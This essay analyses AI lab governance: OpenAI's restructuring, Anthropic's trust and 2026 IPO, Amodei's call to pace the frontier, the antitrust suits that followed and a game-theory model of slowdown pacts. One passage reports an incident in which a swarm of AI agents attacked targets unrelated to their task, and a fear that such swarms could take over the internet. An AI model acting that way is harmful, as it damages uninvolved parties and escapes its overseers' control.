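OpenAI's next investors wanted the company to change its structure. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, on terms that let investors ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 it agreed to a $40 billion round led by the Japanese company SoftBank, at a valuation of $300 billion. The round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year.

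Under these terms, up to $20 billion depended on a publicly known deadline, so anyone whose consent OpenAI needed before then, including Microsoft, could ask for something in return. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, had rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, and had OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also gave up some rights, including the right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing business. It is hard to say how much the deadline improved Microsoft's terms.

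The funding terms reflect two separate investor complaints about OpenAI's old structure. It capped their returns, and it let a nonprofit board overrule them. OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have dealt with both by turning the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit no longer controlled. In May 2025 the company kept the plan to remove the cap but decided that the nonprofit would stay in control.

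SoftBank completed its investment in OpenAI at the end of 2025, even though the nonprofit kept control and SoftBank could have withheld billions of dollars over it. It did so once it had ordinary shares with no limit on their value, which suggests that the earlier cap on returns was the greater obstacle. SoftBank may also have concluded from Altman's return in 2023 that the nonprofit's control would rarely harm its interests.

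Nonprofit control also gave OpenAI some protection. In February 2025 Elon Musk, a co-founder who now ran a competing lab, led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the assets the nonprofit controlled. The board unanimously refused, and Musk could not appeal to outside shareholders, as a hostile bidder for an ordinary company could. A founder with most of the votes could have refused just as easily, so the episode illustrates the advantage of concentrated control over dispersed ownership more than the advantage of an independent board.

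The bid made it harder for OpenAI to buy out its nonprofit cheaply, because it gave the state officials judging the price a figure to compare it with.

### What the attorneys general won

American states supervise charities because nobody owns a charity's assets, which are dedicated to its public purpose. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, so Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California could each have sued to stop the restructuring. With SoftBank's deadline approaching, even a lawsuit that OpenAI eventually won could have cost it billions.

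In May 2025, OpenAI credited talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California when it reversed its plan to end nonprofit control. The final terms secured the nonprofit's powers over directors and releases and required the company to give Delaware advance notice of major governance changes. OpenAI also promised California that it would stay in the state. The nonprofit's stake was worth roughly $130 billion at the $500 billion valuation investors were then using.

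Schelling warned that a commitment may only move the negotiation to the third party who holds it. Here the third party was the nonprofit's board, which had nearly agreed to sell its control in December 2024. The commitment lasted because two elected officials, who answered to voters and could not take OpenAI's shares, won these concessions. Their legal power over OpenAI existed only because it had begun as a charity, so they could not have done the same to xAI or Meta.

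OpenAI's origins as a charity benefited the public considerably but were mostly a disadvantage to the company in these talks. OpenAI had to satisfy two governments that its founder-controlled rivals could ignore, accepted a stricter safety committee than it might have chosen, and spent more than a year reorganizing while trying to raise money. It may have gained credibility with some customers, but nothing in the public record shows that anyone paid more because of it.

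### Musk's lawsuit

Musk also tried to enforce the old promises himself. He had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in its early years, and he sued in 2024, arguing that its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to halt the restructuring but allowed parts of the case to go to trial. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. Musk said he would appeal.

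The case was decided on timing, so it did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. It does show how weak such a promise can be. Musk had money, lawyers and a personal stake, and he still lost before the court reached the main question. A customer or junior researcher who relied on the same promise would have had much less chance of winning.

Musk's own interests also complicated the lawsuit. He controlled a competing lab, so a court order that kept OpenAI short of capital would have helped his business. An outsider with the right to sue will not necessarily use it to protect the mission. A binding commitment is more credible when its enforcer, such as an attorney general, gains nothing by harming the company, which is seldom true of a rival.

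### The votes that Amazon and Google gave up

Court documents made public in 2025 showed that Google then owned 14% of Anthropic and could own no more than 15%. Google had no votes, no board seat and no right to send a board observer. Amazon also invested billions of dollars without getting a board seat. Both investors still hold stock that normally carries no votes.

Two of the world's richest companies accepted Anthropic's structure, but this is weaker support for it than it seems, because they probably had another reason to avoid votes. Competition authorities were examining the links between cloud companies and AI labs, and Britain's authority reviewed both partnerships in 2024. It did not open a full investigation of either. It found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, which would have been harder to argue if Google had held votes and appointed a director.

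Amazon and Google could also influence Anthropic because they supply the computers that run Claude and sell it to their own cloud customers. A supplier that can raise prices or delay chip deliveries may not need a shareholder vote to have influence. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 either, but its job offer did more to bring Altman back as CEO than a single vote could have.

Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, which raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026), is probably the best evidence that ordinary investors tolerated the trust. They bought shares in a company that had an outside check and, at that point, no formal founder control. But they could still hope that a large majority of stockholders would remove the trust if it caused trouble, and some may have expected the founders to gain extra votes later.

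### The November 2026 offering

In November Anthropic offered stock to the public at a proposed price of $70 to $78 a share. Demand was strong enough for the company to charge more, and on November 18 Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 for 980 million Class A shares. The underwriters, the banks that sold the shares, then used their option to buy another 147 million. Selling about 1.1 billion shares at $83 instead of $78 brought in about $5.5 billion more.

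Anthropic's IPO was the largest on record, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that it raised $81.3 billion, not counting the extra shares, compared with $75 billion for SpaceX in June. Investors had thus financed the two largest IPOs in history within six months, those of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, and Anthropic, which has an outside trust.

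The price then swung widely. The table combines figures from Stan; Nolan (2026), *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*; Dina (2026), *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*; and AiSeek (2026), *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*.

| Date in November 2026 | Share price | Compared with $83 |
|---|---|---|
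| 19, highest price | about $111 | +34% |
| 19, close | just over $97 | +17% |
| 20, during trading | about $86 | +4% |
| By the 24th | below $83 | below the offer price |
| Low in the week of the 23rd | $73.85 | −11% |
| 30, close | $106.45 | +28% |

The first-day gain is weak evidence about governance. Banks usually price new shares somewhat below what they expect buyers to pay, and a gain of 17% is close to the long-run average for American IPOs. One analyst called the fall a few days later "the real price discovery", but the lower price didn't last either.

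The stock rose 44% from its low to its close on November 30, though neither the trust nor the founders' share had changed. AiSeek links the recovery to a debate about Anthropic's growth, its spending and proposals to slow some AI development. The recovery also followed a broad fall in technology stocks. If investors valued the trust at 3% or even 10% of the share price, nobody could detect that in movements this large. The dip was also too short to test whether researchers would leave once their stock lost value.

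Other factors affected Anthropic's share price from the start. American stock indexes fell to seven-month lows on the company's first day of trading. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, points to worries about spending on data centers, a scandal at the chip maker Nvidia, and the election of lawmakers who had campaigned against data centers. Anthropic had also reported a loss of $104 billion for January to September, though a single exceptional charge accounted for much of it.

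### Why one share price cannot value the trust

Anthropic raised money in the offering despite having an outside check on its governance, contrary to the prediction that checked governance would scare off public investors. Investors had the trust agreement for more than three weeks before they bought, and they still paid more than Anthropic had first asked.

It does not follow that investors paid extra for the trust. Each Class A share came with the trust, the founders' control and the rest of the business, and investors could not buy one without the others. Write the price as

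P = B + T + F,

where B is what the business would be worth with neither arrangement, T is what the trust adds or subtracts, and F is the same for founder control. Suppose B is $80. Then the price of $83 is consistent with a trust that adds $5 and founder control that subtracts $2. It fits equally well with a trust that subtracts $2 and founder control that adds $5. One price can't separate the two, and nobody knows B either.

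Comparing Anthropic with SpaceX doesn't solve the problem, because SpaceX also has a rocket business. Anthropic was the first company devoted entirely to AI to go public, as Tangermann notes, so investors who wanted shares in such a company had no alternative. Sam Altman said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded the supply. Investors might therefore accept a governance structure they disliked, much as the buyer in the bargaining example accepts a restriction when its other offer is poor.

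One part of the transaction comes closer to showing how much investors value votes. Alongside the public offering, seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought about $26 billion of a separate Class N stock, according to Anthropic. They paid the public offering price of $83 a share. If Class N is the stock that normally carries no votes, as seems likely, buyers paid the same price with or without votes. That would make sense, since the founders' 50.1% gives ordinary votes little effect. But the seven also do business with Anthropic, so they may have had reasons to buy that other investors didn't, and a single price for both classes was convenient.

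Hershey's share price jumped when the trust that controlled it considered selling its stake, news that affected control of the company but not its chocolate business. If Anthropic's trustees blocked a product, or stockholders moved to dissolve the trust, the change in share price that day could similarly help separate investors' opinions of the trust from their opinions of the founders, and would be more informative than the IPO. Investors would still be pricing their own interests, so a fall after the trustees stopped a dangerous release might mean the check was working as the public would want.

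The more immediate test is investors' patience. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years as a public company asking investors to wait while it burns billions of dollars. Shareholders who cannot outvote the founders can do little except wait or sell. Anthropic has already raised $117 billion, so it can withstand some selling, but a low share price would make it harder to raise more capital or pay researchers in stock.

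### Amodei's call to slow down together

On September 12, 2026, two months before the IPO, Amodei published an essay on his website, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), asking AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

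Amodei had three steps in mind:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own. Amodei wrote that the second step needed the whole industry and the third needed governments. Labs would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Amodei made clear that this did not mean halting training.

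The condition has a commercial reason as well as a technical one. Amodei argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A lab that slowed down alone would lose that advantage. In February, for much the same reason, Anthropic had dropped its earlier promise to pause.

### How rivals replied

Several industry leaders quickly backed Dario Amodei's call to slow down. Sam Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported the call (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier. Nvidia sells the chips labs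 use to train their models, so it had an obvious interest in speed.

This was the fastest case of the race to the top so far. Anthropic announced a safety practice, and OpenAI, its main rival, promised the same day to match it. But the practice was the least demanding of the three steps. Evaluators need desks, badges and laptops, and under Anthropic's version they may publish what they find, which could embarrass a lab without slowing it down much. OpenAI also had other reasons to accept. It had just had an incident linked to its name, and Altman said his company had been discussing pacing for weeks.

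None of the replies depended on an outside check. Amodei and Altman made their promises as chief executives. Musk replied with three words of support, although he controls most of SpaceX's votes and so could commit it more firmly than Amodei or Altman could commit their companies. By the attribution test, a founder-controlled lab with Anthropic's standing could have started the same exchange.

Critics doubted that the promises would restrain anyone. Dave Karpf, who writes about the technology industry, objects that the industry would be policing itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to go public. A lab in the lead may well benefit if everyone slows by the same amount, because its rivals then have less chance to catch up. The proposal may still be sincere, but a lab in second place has reason to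 ask for different terms.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticizes the comparison with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they watch. He argues that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator at Anthropic can publish a damaging report but cannot fine the company or stop a training run. The chemical industry's early years under a code without penalties support his argument, though outside inspection seems to have helped in other industries.

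### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act normally makes it illegal for competitors in the United States to agree to hold back a product. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let labs hold certain safety discussions. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

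On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint is based on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. The plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they cite the request for a waiver as proof that the labs knew they were coordinating. They do not claim that the labs' safety concerns are fake. They want triple damages and a court order to end the alleged agreement.

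Some opponents of large technology companies also reject the waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", though they too want a way to structure talks about safety. In Europe, labs cannot request such a waiver. Constantin reports that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 and informally protects standards agreed between competitors only if they concern sustainability.

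The lawsuit may fail, since exchanging approving posts falls short of agreeing to release fewer or weaker models. But it shows a difficulty with any bargain between labs. Clearer and firmer promises can do more for safety, but they also make the labs look more like a cartel.

### Could a lab bind itself and get a promise in return?

Suppose two labs each choose between slowing down and racing. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because racing raises the danger and expense for both. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 4.

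A lab that commits to slowing down no matter what happens makes itself worse off. Its rival then gets a payoff of 3 by slowing and 4 by racing, so the rival races. This is the objection to promising a unilateral pause, and it is stronger when trustees can enforce the promise, because the lab can't change course after the rival takes advantage.

A conditional promise works better. If the first lab will slow down only while the rival does, the rival gets 3 by slowing and 1 by racing openly. The rival should slow down, provided it can't cheat and believes the promise.

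Take cheating first. Let d be the probability that someone catches a lab that races in secret, in time for the other to start racing too. The cheat then expects 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d, which is less than 3 only if

d > 1/3.

Embedded evaluators are meant to raise d, which is why Amodei calls them the key to verifying any commitment to pace. But the required d depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff is 10 instead of 4, d has to exceed about 0.78, so labs that expect to build the most valuable technology in history would need inspectors who miss very little.

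An outside check could help with the other condition. A rival that slows down risks Anthropic racing anyway. If the rival thinks Anthropic will keep its word with probability k, it expects a payoff of 3k from slowing and 1 from racing, so it needs k to be above 1/3. A chief executive under pressure from shareholders can easily abandon a pledge. Trustees who own no stock and have the power to enforce the pledge could raise k. This is probably the strongest bargaining argument for checked governance at an AI lab, because a competitor has no reason to rely on the lab's goodwill.

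Anthropic's trustees cannot yet directly enforce a pledge to rival labs not to speed up research. The closest power they have is a veto over some Risk Reports, where a lab leaving such a pact would be tempted to argue that its rivals are just as dangerous. But a lab could speed up its research for months before it needed a Risk Report.

OpenAI's safety committee could play a similar part by blocking a model's early release. Google, Meta and SpaceX have no comparable body, and founders who control most of the votes can change their minds. A pact also becomes more fragile as more labs join. If Anthropic thought each of its four main American rivals had an 80% chance of keeping a promise, independently of the others, the chance of all four keeping it would be only 41%. Labs in China would be outside the pact.

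A lab could make its promise more credible without new trustees, for instance by signing a contract that lets an evaluator or a state official sue if the lab breaks the terms. A lab that limits itself without consulting anyone is fairly safe under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the antitrust provision that covers agreements. But if it offers to slow down on condition that its competitors do the same, and they accept, a court could treat that exchange as an agreement. An unconditional promise is therefore easier to defend in court, but it is less useful because it gives rivals a reason to race.

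### From promises to legislation

By November, Amodei was putting more weight on the law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and that a White House accord had encouraged similar steps across the industry. Anthropic had also taken some first steps towards following the proposed rules voluntarily, which he hoped to "formalize over time", but management can withdraw them until that happens.

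The essay also describes how Anthropic puts pressure on rivals without any agreement. When a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way to get competitors to change, and hard to call a conspiracy. But it works for any practice that recruits care about, and Amodei doesn't say that any recruit cited the trust as a reason for joining.

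He also concedes that this pressure works best for the leading company, although staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The pressure is therefore a poor substitute for a pact to slow down. A lab that paused to set an example could lose the lead that made others follow it, whereas a law would apply to the leader and its rivals at the same time. Congress could also permit the safety talks challenged in the September lawsuit. Anthropic would then no longer need its trustees to convince rivals that it would keep its word about how fast it develops AI, because a regulator could check every lab.
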